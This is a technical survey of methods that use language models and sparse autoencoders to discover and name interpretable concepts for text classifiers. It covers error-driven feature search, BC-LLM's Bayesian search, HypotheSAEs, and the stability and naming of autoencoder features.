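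Few features from the first list were kept. One of the ten original features remained for AG News, and three remained for GoEmotions. For credit risk, the number is two according to the paper's text but seven according to a diagram. The account of AG News is also inconsistent. According to an appendix, no later list improved on the first, which conflicts with the nine new features and different test accuracy.

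Some replacements were more specific. On GoEmotions, a feature about concrete threats, which points to anger, replaced one about exclamation marks. But several of the final features are close to word lists, such as "sad, disappointed, loss, heartbroken", partly because the prompt asks for specific words and phrases and forbids subjective judgements. "Contains explicit sadness or loss markers" also nearly restates the label "sadness", and feedback based on accuracy does not discourage this.

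The evidence for these gains is thin. Each dataset had 500 texts, 100 of them for testing, and the percentages are averages over three ways of splitting the data, so each method gave 300 answers per dataset. Changing from the first list to the evolved one raised the number of correct answers from 104 to 123 on GoEmotions and from 196 to 207 on credit risk, but lowered it from 248 to 244 on AG News. The first list's accuracy varied between splits with a standard deviation of 6.2 points on GoEmotions, about as large as the gain there, and 5.7 points on credit risk, which is larger than the gain there.

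The revisions also appear to fit some noise. On GoEmotions, the first accepted revision raised cross-validation accuracy by 10 to 12 points, but the final list gained only 6.3 points on the test texts. The program had picked the list with the best cross-validation score, which is partly due to luck. Most of the improvement came early, and Butler and colleagues recommend stopping after five to ten rounds.

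### Do the errors help, or only the extra attempts?

A method that revises its list 15 times has 15 more chances to find a good one, so measuring the value of feedback requires a comparison with the same number of attempts made without feedback. Butler and colleagues don't make this comparison. *LLM-FE* (2025), which creates features for tabular data, has a similar limitation. Removing its repeated refinement reduced performance more than any other change, but this probably removed the extra attempts as well as the feedback.

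Barlier and Skrlj made a fairer comparison in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), using 60,000 to 80,000 texts per dataset. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-5.4 proposed about 90 features, each with a small set of possible answers, and the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano scored them. A program then chose up to ten features from all those proposed so far. The final model also used information outside the text, such as a project's funding goal.

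The feedback consisted of pairs the classifier had ranked the wrong way round. In an example for the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the classifier gave a 35% chance of success to a "Smart Herb Garden", which succeeded, and 62% to "Revolutionary concept changes everything", which failed. GPT-5.4 had to propose a feature that separates the two, such as how specific the title is. GPT-5.4 also received pairs the classifier had ranked correctly, so that it wouldn't propose features that duplicated information the classifier already captured.

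The version without feedback had the same number of rounds and proposals. It received the best features so far and a list of those already tried, but not the classifier's errors. The table shows how much each version improved AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Task | Gain with errors | Gain without errors | Round in which the version with errors caught up with the other's final result |
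|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter success | 0.0225 | 0.0212 | 4 |
| Helpful book reviews | 0.0731 | 0.0679 | 3 |
| Good programming questions | 0.0761 | 0.0752 | 9 |

Showing the language model the classifier's errors made the search much faster, but after 15 rounds the search without them gave nearly the same result. The largest difference, for book reviews, was about half a percentage point of AUC. Barlier and Skrlj don't report how much these figures vary between repeated runs, so the two smaller differences could be chance. The model that wasn't shown errors also seems to have been shown no texts, so part of the speedup may come from having any examples, and random ones might have worked almost as well.

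An earlier study found no benefit from showing GPT-4o its errors, but some from showing it how accurate its earlier descriptions had been. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) asked GPT-4o for descriptions that distinguish one group from another, such as genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. On the three of their five tasks that used only text, the best description had an average accuracy of 67.8% when GPT-4o saw no examples and made all its proposals at once. Accuracy was 65.2% when GPT-4o updated its descriptions from mistakes, using a method called HypoGeniC. It was 69.1% when GPT-4o saw only a ranking of its earlier descriptions by accuracy, and 70.4% when it saw examples as well.

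On most tasks, the examples also seemed to have little effect on GPT-4o. When Liu and colleagues swapped the labels, for example marking healthy online comments as unhealthy and vice versa, accuracy mostly stayed within three points of GPT-4o's accuracy without examples. The exception was hotel reviews, where it fell by about 4.5 points. If a model relies mainly on its prior assumptions about a task, it is unlikely to learn much from a few misclassified texts.

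But the test was unfavourable to error-driven proposals. GPT-4o received at most two mistakes per group before each update, and each description had to classify the texts by itself. "Mentions a limited menu" would predict a restaurant's rating poorly on its own, but it can correct a model that already accounts for the food. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes a more flexible system, ExperiGen, which can also test its hypotheses by running code. It had the highest accuracy in nine of ten comparisons with HypoGeniC and other methods, though this doesn't show how much of the advantage came from using errors.

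Feedback therefore seems most useful when it is hard to tell from the label names how people applied them, and when there are enough labelled texts to distinguish a real improvement from chance. It also saves money if each round is expensive. For a task like sorting news by topic, a single good request may be enough. Anyone who uses errors should test each new concept on texts that weren't used to propose it, and check whether the error came from a missing concept or from a wrong score on an existing one.

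## Can a statistical search correct a language model's poor proposals?

BC-LLM, a system Feng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, tests every new concept on texts that the language model didn't use to propose it. Unlike TBM, it also reconsiders each concept on its list several times. Most experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

The B in BC-LLM stands for "Bayesian", which refers to a way of updating beliefs. A prior describes how plausible each possible list of concepts is before anyone looks at the data, and a posterior describes how plausible it is afterwards. BC-LLM uses the language model's general knowledge as the prior. A program then moves from list to list, spending most of its time on lists with a high posterior.

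### The loop

The list has a fixed number of concepts, K, and a logistic regression predicts the label from their scores. To create the initial list, the language model writes short keyphrases for every text, such as "long wait" or "overpriced". A regression finds the keyphrases that best predict the label, and the language model turns them into K yes/no questions.

The program then reconsiders the concepts one at a time. Suppose that a restaurant vocabulary consists of food, service and noise, and that it is noise's turn (the example is invented):

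1. The program sets aside a random half of the texts.
2. It drops noise and fits a regression to the other half, using the scores for food and service together with all the keyphrases. Keyphrases with large weights point to what food and service fail to predict. Here they might be "overpriced" and "hidden fee".
3. The language model sees the remaining concepts and the top keyphrases, and proposes ten replacements, such as "Does the reviewer complain about the price?" The prompt forbids questions that join two ideas, that nearly always get a "yes", or that would agree with an existing concept on more than 95% of texts.
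4. The language model answers all ten questions about every text, with one request per text.
5. The program picks one candidate at random, favouring those that predict the held-out labels well, and decides whether it should replace noise.

The next concept gets a new random split. A round ends once every concept has had a turn. The experiments ran for five rounds.

The keyphrases summarise hundreds of texts at once, while TBM's prompt contains 20 difficult texts. But if the language model leaves "sarcastic" out of the keyphrases, the regression can't show that sarcasm matters.

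### Why the language model sees only half of the data

The simplest way to replace a concept would be to ask the language model for a new one without showing it any data. The program could then test the proposal fairly against the data, but a model relying only on general knowledge will propose many irrelevant concepts. The program has to score each one on the whole dataset before rejecting it, so the search is slow.

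Showing the language model all the data should produce better proposals, but it removes the search's check on them. The search follows the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which corrects for how often the model proposes each concept, so that a concept isn't favored just because it is proposed often. Suppose the full data make concept A three times as plausible as concept B, and a language model that has seen all the data also proposes A three times as often. The rule multiplies by 3 for plausibility and divides by 3 for frequency, which gives 1, meaning certain acceptance. The same cancellation happens for every proposal. This would be harmless if language models weighed evidence perfectly, but they don't, so bad proposals would be accepted too.

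BC-LLM therefore uses one half of the data to guide the proposals and the other half to judge them. For a single candidate, the rule is:

P(accept) = min(1, L_new / L_old) = min(1, e^(ℓ_new − ℓ_old))

L is the probability the model gives to the true labels of the held-out texts, and ℓ is the logarithm of L. Values of ℓ closer to zero are better. Suppose there are 100 held-out texts and ℓ is −52 with the old concept. The model then typically gives the true label a probability of about 59%.

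| ℓ with the new concept | Typical probability of the true label | e^(ℓ_new − ℓ_old) | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 61% | e² ≈ 7.4 | 100% |
| −54 | 58% | e⁻² ≈ 0.135 | 13.5% |

The search deliberately accepts a slightly worse concept now and then. This lets it leave a list that no single replacement would improve, and makes it spend time on each list according to how plausible the list is. It becomes less likely to accept a worse concept as the data grow. With 1,000 held-out texts and the same average difference, the comparison is −540 against −520, and the chance of acceptance is about two in a billion.

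Feng and colleagues don't test a version that accepts every proposal, so their results don't show how much the check contributes. *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) makes that comparison for a related method, which searches for whole written rules instead of lists of concepts. On a task where the hidden rule was whether four numbers had an even sum, accuracy was 97.2% with the check and 75.0% without it. The task was small and synthetic, with three runs per version, and the version with the check reached only 90.6% on it in the paper's main results. The check made no real difference on another task, where both versions were nearly perfect.

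### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Feng and colleagues prove that, as the number of training texts grows, the search spends almost all its time on the best list. This list contains the K concepts whose scores, given ideal weights, would most accurately predict the labels of new texts. The theorem holds even if the language model's beliefs are inconsistent or logistic regression is the wrong kind of model for the data.

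The main conditions, besides independent texts from a single source, are:

- One list is better than all others by a clear margin.
- The number of concepts that the language model might propose doesn't grow too fast as texts are added.
- No concept on a list nearly duplicates the others.
- Whichever concepts remain after a drop, the best replacement belongs to the best list, and the language model has at least some fixed chance of proposing it.

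The last condition is hard to meet. "Disappointing meal" might be the best addition to a poor list without belonging to the best list. A statistical search can also reject bad proposals, but it can't add a concept the language model never proposes, no matter how much data it has.

The theorem also doesn't establish how many texts are enough, and it applies to a search that runs indefinitely. With a few hundred texts and five rounds, the search may end with a poor list.

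The theorem doesn't protect against leaky concepts either, because the best list is the most predictive one. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, ran into both problems with HACHI, a simpler successor to BC-LLM that keeps the best candidate if it improves predictions on held-out data. One task was to predict which children with a head injury had a brain injury. The first list included "brain bleed", which doctors usually know about only after a scan, but some children had arrived from other hospitals with a diagnosis already in their notes. Testing on held-out notes couldn't reveal the leak because those notes contained the same clue, but the clinical team noticed it when they read the list.

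The other task was to predict kidney injury after surgery. The team first asked only for concepts about the patient, and the resulting model had an AUC of 0.60. They then asked for concepts about the operation too, requested more specific concepts and added a clinician's suggestions, and the AUC rose to 0.70. The search had worked properly in the first round, but the prompt had limited it to concepts that left out the operation.

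### A test with known concepts

To check whether BC-LLM finds the right concepts, Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and generated an artificial outcome from five facts about each patient:

log-odds = 4 × unemployed + 4 × retired + 4 × alcohol − 4 × smoking + 5 × drugs

Each fact is 1 or 0, and the last three cover past and present use. A retired patient with none of the other four has a 98% chance of the outcome, while one who also smokes has a 50% chance. The prompts didn't include the outcome's meaning, so the language model couldn't guess the concepts from the outcome's name.

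BC-LLM looked for six concepts in 100 to 800 notes, and the researchers tested its predictions on 500 others. It predicted better than a method that asks for concepts once and a method that adds concepts in response to errors, and it recovered more of the five facts. Its lead over both methods grew with the number of notes. With 400 notes, it predicted as well as a model that had been given the correct concepts.

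The test suited BC-LLM in some respects. The outcome actually came from a logistic regression on yes/no concepts, with large weights, and the notes included a section on social history, where such facts usually appear. The standard for recovering a concept was also fairly loose, since a proposed question counted if its scores correlated above 0.5 with the true concept's scores, in either direction. A question about smoking history could therefore count as one about current smoking.

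In a test on bird photographs, BC-LLM's accuracy also depended less on the choice of language model. With GPT-4o mini, BC-LLM reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 64.0% for asking the model once and 53.8% for the error-driven method. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 66.5%, 58.3% and 64.0%, respectively. BC-LLM ranked first with both models, while the second-best method was asking once with GPT-4o mini and the error-driven method with Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, BC-LLM's lead over the second-best method was small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

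### Hospital readmissions

The real-world test was to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital after discharge. The hospital already had a model based on laboratory results and other measurements, with an AUC of 0.60. Feng and colleagues combined this model's prediction with four concepts from the discharge notes. They used GPT-4o, with 1,000 patients for training and 500 for testing.

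| Method for choosing the concepts | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 0.64 | 0.58 to 0.70 |
| Asking once | 0.59 | 0.52 to 0.65 |
| Adding concepts in response to errors | 0.59 | 0.52 to 0.66 |

The two rival methods did no better than the hospital's existing model. BC-LLM did somewhat better, but with only 500 patients, the intervals overlap too much to tell which method is best. An AUC of 0.64 is also modest, since guessing gives 0.5.

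Four clinicians then rated the relevance of each concept from 1 to 3 without knowing which method had produced it. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, and no other method's average exceeded 2.1. The clinicians also liked that some concepts suggested something the hospital could do, such as making sure patients had follow-up appointments.

Ratings like these can vary a lot between clinicians. In *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement*, Vossler, Feng and colleagues (2026) had six reviewers at a San Francisco hospital rate possible reasons for long stays on a five-point scale. Pairs of reviewers gave the same rating only 31.5% of the time, although 72.6% of their ratings were within one point. A gap of 0.4 points among four raters is therefore encouraging but weak evidence.

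### What many lists tell a reader

BC-LLM's output is a collection of lists, and its prediction is an average over them. The share of lists that contain a concept estimates how strongly the data support it. For readmissions, the shares were:

| Concept | Share of lists |
|---|---|
| History of drug use | 76% |
| Complex medical history | 59% |
| Hypertension | 47% |
| Heart failure with reduced pumping capacity | 47% |
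| Uncontrolled diabetes | 41% |
| Frequent hospital admissions | 29% |
| Follow-up appointments scheduled | 29% |
| Multiple medications | 12% |
| Stable at discharge | 12% |
| Substance dependence | 6% |

A single list of four might contain the first four concepts. A doctor who saw only that list could conclude that hypertension matters and diabetes doesn't, even though the search found almost equal support for both.

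The shares can be misleading when concepts overlap. In the simulation, BC-LLM kept switching between wordings of the smoking question that couldn't be told apart using the data. Each wording can then have a low share even if nearly every list includes one of them. The reader has to add up the shares of such variants, after checking that no list contains more than one.

The percentages are also less precise than they look. All are multiples of one seventeenth, so they seem to come from just 17 lists, and the percentages for hypertension and diabetes differ by a single list. Each list differs from the one before by at most one concept, so the 17 lists contain much less information than 17 separate searches would. Feng and colleagues recommend about ten rounds to measure uncertainty, but used five.

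A search can also get stuck. In *WorldLLM* (2025), which uses a similar search to find theories about how an environment behaves, the share of accepted proposals fell from about 20% to 2%. If the same happened in BC-LLM, a concept could appear in most of the lists just because the search was stuck. HACHI runs several searches with different random seeds and compares the results, which makes the problem easier to notice.

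*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds a set of bottleneck models with near-best accuracy, chosen to differ as much as possible in how they reach their predictions. The set shows how much explanations from similarly accurate models can differ, but not which of them the data best support.

### The cost of searching

The usual alternative to a search is to score a large fixed pool of concepts and then select from it. Feng and colleagues argue that searching takes far fewer requests, about n × T × K for n texts, T rounds and K concepts, compared with n × W for a fixed pool of W concepts. The table applies these formulas to 1,000 texts, five rounds, five concepts and a pool of 500.

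| Method | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| BC-LLM, ten questions per request | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Fixed pool, one question per request | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Fixed pool, ten questions per request | 50,000 | 500,000 |

BC-LLM also needs a few thousand more requests, mainly to write the keyphrases and score the first list. The 20-fold reduction in requests in the first two rows comes mostly from putting ten questions into each request, which works just as well for a fixed pool. If both methods do this, the reduction is about twofold, and it disappears for a pool of 250 concepts. The requests for a fixed pool can also run in parallel, whereas each step of the search has to wait for the previous one.

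Falling prices weaken the cost argument further. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years after models first reach that score. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not reading reviews, but the slower rate is probably the better guide here because models have been able to spot a complaint about prices for years. As an invented example, if scoring a pool costs $1,000 and searching costs $500, the search saves $500 now but about $106 a year later at that rate.

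The better reason to search is that a fixed pool may not contain the right concept, however cheap the pool is to score. Lower prices also make it affordable to run the search for more rounds and from several starting points. The percentages would then be more reliable because they would be based on more than 17 lists.

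## Can concepts be found in the data first and named afterwards?

Even BC-LLM can only choose among concepts that a language model proposes. Other methods, like AnyBottle, first find patterns in the texts, usually with a sparse autoencoder, and then name them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into an intermediate list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. A sparse autoencoder can use a list longer than the input, but only a few of the numbers can be above zero for any one text. It is designed this way because a large collection of reviews touches on many concepts, while a single review touches on only a few. Each position in the list is called a feature, and it is active on a text when its number is above zero.

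Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, train such a network on text embeddings. For a text with embedding e, it computes:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂))

ê = W₂z + b₃

The Ws are tables of weights and the bs are constants. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU then sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. The result, z, is the list of features, and ê is the rebuilt embedding. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared error ‖e − ê‖² across all texts. Each column of W₂ is a direction, the pattern that one feature contributes to the rebuilt embedding.

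The real embeddings have 1,536 numbers each, but an invented example with two numbers shows the principle. Suppose there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), only one can be active at a time, and all the constants are zero. Each feature's value before TopK is then the dot product of its direction and the embedding.

| Review | Embedding | Values before TopK | Active feature | Rebuilt embedding | Squared error |
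|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The waiter was rude. | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.0, 0.1, 0.68 | First, at 1.0 | (1.0, 0) | 0.01 |
| They charged us twice. | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.1, 0.8, 0.70 | Second, at 0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0.01 |
| We waited an hour. | (0.9, 1.2) | 0.9, 1.2, 1.5 | Third, at 1.5 | (0.9, 1.2) | 0 |

If two features could be active at once, the first two alone could rebuild every embedding exactly. They would just be the original two numbers, and the first would be almost as high for the long wait as for the rude waiter. Allowing only one active feature favors a separate direction for waiting.

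The network produces only numbers. To find out that the first feature is about rudeness, someone has to read the reviews that activate it.

### From features to tested names

HypotheSAEs, the method of Movva and colleagues, has four steps:

1. **Find features.** A sparse autoencoder learns from the embeddings of the dataset's texts, without seeing their labels.
2. **Select.** A lasso, which is a regression that sets most weights to zero, picks the features that best predict the label. In the main tests there were 20.
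3. **Name.** For each feature, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and proposes a concept that is present in the first ten and absent from the others. It does this three times with different samples. GPT-4o mini then applies each proposal to 200 texts, and the proposal that best separates strong from weak activation becomes the name.
4. **Test.** GPT-4o mini scores all 20 names on texts that played no part in the earlier steps. A regression shows which names still predict the label once the others are known.

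The size of the autoencoder affects how broad or narrow its features are. An autoencoder for restaurant reviews might have one feature for mentions of price if it has 16 features in total, and separate features for high and low prices if it has 32. For news headlines, the researchers combined the features of a small and a larger autoencoder so that the regression could select from both broad and narrow features.

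### Topics, headlines and speeches

The researchers first tested the method on tasks with known answers. In the first test, Wikipedia articles were labeled positive if they belonged to any of the five most common narrow topics, and the method had to recover those five. A second test used 15 topics, and a third used five topics of US Congress bills. The researchers compared the method with three others. BERTopic groups texts with similar embeddings. NLParam trains a small network to predict the label and has a language model name its neurons. HypoGeniC, the error-driven method from the section on classifier errors, asks a language model for concepts directly.

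HypotheSAEs matched the true topics with F1 scores of 0.58, 0.47 and 0.67 on the three tests. BERTopic came second with 0.48, 0.40 and 0.65, and neither of the others exceeded 0.32. The paper's abstract reports a gain of at least 0.06, which fits the average over the three tests, but the gain on bills was only 0.02. Most of the errors were in how broad or narrow the topics were. The method found "episodes of The Simpsons" exactly, but it produced "a New York State Route" where the true topic was roads in the whole northeastern United States.

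The other tests used real outcomes: which of two headlines for the same article got more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gave, and whether a Republican or a Democrat gave a speech in Congress. The table shows how many of each method's 20 concepts were significant predictors on new texts, then how accurate all 20 were together, measured by AUC for headlines and speeches and by R² (the share of variation explained) for restaurant reviews. The last column shows the cost for the speeches only, at January 2025 prices.

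| Method | Headlines | Restaurants | Speeches | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 10 hours, $11.02 |

In total, 45 of HypotheSAEs' 60 concepts were significant, compared with 24 for the next best method. HypotheSAEs takes little compute because one pass through the autoencoder gives the values of all features for a text, so the language model is needed only for the 20 selected features. By contrast, NLParam and HypoGeniC query a language model about every candidate and every training text.

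The comparison wasn't entirely equal. To limit the cost, NLParam and HypoGeniC trained on at most 20,000 texts, while HypotheSAEs used 114,000 speeches and 200,000 restaurant reviews. HypoGeniC also used GPT-4o mini for its proposals, while the other methods used GPT-4o.

HypoGeniC's higher accuracy on restaurants came partly from leaky concepts such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". HypotheSAEs found more specific concepts, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices, but its restaurant list had several near-duplicates about rude staff and two concepts about enthusiastic exclamation marks. With 10,000 test reviews, even a concept that adds very little to the others can be statistically significant.

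Some concepts in the speeches were political, such as criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy, which was associated with Democrats. Others reflected how Congress works. Speeches with the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" were 30 percentage points more likely to be by Republicans, probably because Republicans held the majority in 2005–07 and managed the Senate's schedule. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a way to account for background factors when selecting concepts.

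The method also added to what earlier studies had found in the same data. Economists had already listed 300 short phrases that distinguish the two parties, and counts of these phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 concepts, of which 33 were significant, and adding those 33 raised the AUC to 0.74. The concepts were also easier to interpret. Democrats use the phrase "oil companies" more often, but a reader can't tell from the phrase alone whether they support or oppose the companies. The matching concept is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

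To find out what the autoencoder contributes, the researchers repeated the real tests without it, applying the lasso directly to the numbers in the text embeddings. The average prediction score fell only slightly, from 0.717 to 0.706. But only 30 of the 60 concepts were significant, and the names fitted much less well, with an average F1 of 0.55 instead of 0.84. The autoencoder therefore helps mainly by producing features that a language model can name.

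### Comparing collections of text

HypotheSAEs trains a new autoencoder for every dataset. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead use a ready-made one with about 61,500 features that already have names. It was developed for the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Llama reads a document word by word, and each feature's value for the document is the highest value it reaches at any word. Anyone can apply this vocabulary to new texts without training an autoencoder.

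The simplest use is to compare two collections by counting how many documents activate each feature. Jiang and colleagues gave Grok-4 and nine other leading models of the time the same 1,000 chat prompts and looked for features that were more common in Grok-4's answers. They renamed the 200 features with the largest differences, had a language model summarise them in up to ten statements, and had another model check each statement against every answer. Grok-4 pointed out ambiguities more often (by 20 percentage points) and invited further conversation more often (by 46 points). For example, when a prompt described eggs in a carton and then asked how many had left the "basket", Grok-4 noted that the prompt had not mentioned a basket before and answered for several possible meanings.

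The differences found this way were larger on average than those a language model found by reading pairs of answers. The language model also cost two to eight times as much, partly because it had to reread all the answers for each new comparison, while the feature values can be stored and reused.

Across five generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, answers increasingly acknowledged trade-offs. From GPT-4.1 onwards, they also offered personalised follow-ups. In the training data of Tulu-3, an open model, the same features showed that prompts with mathematics, lists and formulas tended to have answers with a feature for "hope", because answers to mathematics problems contained the stock phrase "I hope it is correct". The researchers then tested Tulu-3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase and sometimes used it for programming questions too. A language model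 had missed this correlation when it searched the same data.

With so many features, some differences will arise by chance. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) gives an example with 10,000 concepts, of which an experiment affects 100. At best, a standard test at the 5% level would find all 100, along with about 495 of the other 9,900, so 83% of its discoveries would be false. Carlson proposes a stricter test that limits the chance of more than a chosen number of false discoveries. This test works with a few hundred texts, such as survey answers, because the autoencoder has already learned its features from other data.

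### Unknown concepts and known ones

Other studies from 2025 were much less favourable to sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues tried 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers did no better with autoencoder features than with the language model's original numbers. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found four methods that detected them better than an autoencoder, including asking a language model. Prompting was also better than strengthening a feature at making a model write about a concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

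*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), by the five researchers behind HypotheSAEs, replied that in all of these tasks, someone specifies the concept in advance. In the headline task, the concept is what the method has to find. It may be a familiar one, like surprise, but nobody knew beforehand that it predicted clicks. The paper argues that autoencoders are well suited to finding concepts that are unknown in this sense, even if other methods are better at detecting known ones.

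They give two reasons for the difference. The first is that an autoencoder rebuilds the original numbers imperfectly, so a classifier that uses its features has less information than one that uses the originals. This matters when the task is to detect a particular concept as accurately as possible, but when the task is to find a concept, it is more important that the list be broad enough to contain the answer and short enough to search. The second is that errors are easier to catch when finding concepts. If a feature for surprise is inactive on some headlines about surprise, a language model can rescore all the headlines for surprise to check whether the concept really predicts clicks.

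Peng, Movva and colleagues accept that some researchers care mostly about known concepts, and that autoencoders may improve on tasks involving those concepts too. A stronger objection is that language models can also suggest concepts nobody has specified, as they do in most of the systems in the earlier sections. The evidence that autoencoders do this better comes mainly from comparisons with methods that used GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini and gave the model few texts at a time. A model from late 2026 that reads thousands of reviews in one request would be harder to beat, and neither paper includes such a test.

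A concept bottleneck model requires both finding concepts and detecting them in every new text. The argument therefore supports using the autoencoder to find the concepts and a language model to score them.

### Do the same features come back?

If the features reflect real patterns in the texts, training the autoencoder again should produce roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of the features. They conclude that a set of features is a useful way to break down a model's internal activations, but not a complete list of the concepts the model uses.

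Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem is less serious for the features that matter most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the input and make predictions, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare details of wording.

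Even the unstable features carried some signal, since different runs often captured the same small group of patterns but divided it differently. In a restaurant vocabulary, one run might have a feature for rude staff and another for slow staff, while a second run has one for bad service in general and one for wait times. Both pairs could cover much the same complaints, but comparing the features one by one would show no match.

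Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that embeddings are sums of a fixed set of basic features, and prove that under certain conditions a larger autoencoder recovers more of them, starting with the most common. They also trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 90 million texts, using two recent embedding models. Two features matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature autoencoder had a match in every larger one.

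They also trained autoencoders on different collections of text, and 26% to 59% of the features matched between them. For principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the share was usually close to zero and never above 15%.

The figures of 30% and 70% aren't directly comparable. The first compares different random starts of a very large autoencoder trained on a language model's internal activations, while the second compares different sizes of a much smaller autoencoder trained on text embeddings. Both can be true if common concepts tend to reappear and rare ones don't, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that common features were more likely to persist. This is encouraging for a vocabulary of 20 broad concepts. But HypotheSAEs trained its headline autoencoders on only about 14,000 headlines, so its features may be less stable than those learned from 90 million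 texts. Training several times and keeping the features that reappear is a precaution that takes little compute.

It is also unclear how much better autoencoders can become. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested several designs on artificial data made by adding up known features, which is the ideal case for the method. None recovered the features perfectly. However, the autoencoders had room for only 4,096 features and the data contained 16,384, so it is unknown how much a larger one would have recovered.

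### Broad features with missing cases

A larger autoencoder can also lose a broad feature that a smaller one had. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain this with a hypothetical set of texts about dogs or cats, whose embeddings contain one pattern for pets in general and one for each animal.

- If the autoencoder has room for one feature, its best choice is a feature for pets, which is active on all the texts.
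- If it has room for two, its best choice is one for dogs and one for cats, each of which includes the general pet pattern. No feature is active on all the texts any more. Researchers call this feature splitting.
- If it has room for three, it can have separate features for pets, dogs and cats.

A related fault is feature absorption, in which the broad feature remains but is inactive on cases covered by a narrower feature. For example, a "pet" feature may be inactive on text about dogs because a combined "pet and dog" feature reconstructs the embedding with one active feature instead of two, which helps when only a few can be active at once.

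Both effects appear in features for the first letters of a text. The table shows how often the best feature for "starts with a" was active on texts that start with "a", broken down by second letter.

| Features in the autoencoder | Starts with "ab" | Starts with "ap" | Starts with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, narrower features had replaced the broad feature in most cases. For example, a separate feature was active on 87% of the texts starting with "ab". The largest autoencoder had both the broad feature and the narrow ones. The loss also disappeared when the researchers let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features per text as the largest one. A practical remedy is therefore to raise that limit as well as the total number of features.

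Absorption can leave a concept vocabulary with a feature for "complains about the service" that is inactive whenever the complaint is about rudeness. A model that uses the feature's values directly will then give an angry review about a rude waiter a zero for service. Naming the feature can repair this, as long as the name is broad enough, because a language model that scores the review against the name will answer "yes".

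### What the name leaves out

The name often doesn't fit the feature exactly. It can be too narrow if the language model is given only the strongest examples. On the Wikipedia articles, sampling texts from the top tenth led to names such as "articles about Napoleon" for a feature that was also active on other European leaders. Sampling from the top fifth gave better names.

Names can also be too broad. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) attributes this partly to contrast texts that are too easy to tell apart from the real examples. If a feature responds to complaints about waiting for the bill and the contrast texts are about football, the name "restaurant complaints" separates the two sets perfectly, even though it is too broad. The remedy is to test the name on texts that closely resemble the real examples but don't activate the feature, such as complaints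 about waiting for a table.

Some features have no good name because they mix several concepts. One feature in the study by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg was active on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about the robots in the *Transformers* films. In a larger autoencoder, each of these had its own feature. If a bottleneck model used the mixed feature under the name "transformation", it would use an unrelated concept to explain a prediction about a film.

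HypotheSAEs avoids this mismatch because the final model uses the name's scores and not the feature's values. The explanation then shows the same concept that the model used. Movva and colleagues also prove a limit on how much predictive power the switch can cost. They measure a concept's separation S, which is the difference between the average label of texts with the concept and of texts without it. For labels between 0 and 1:

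|S(name) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

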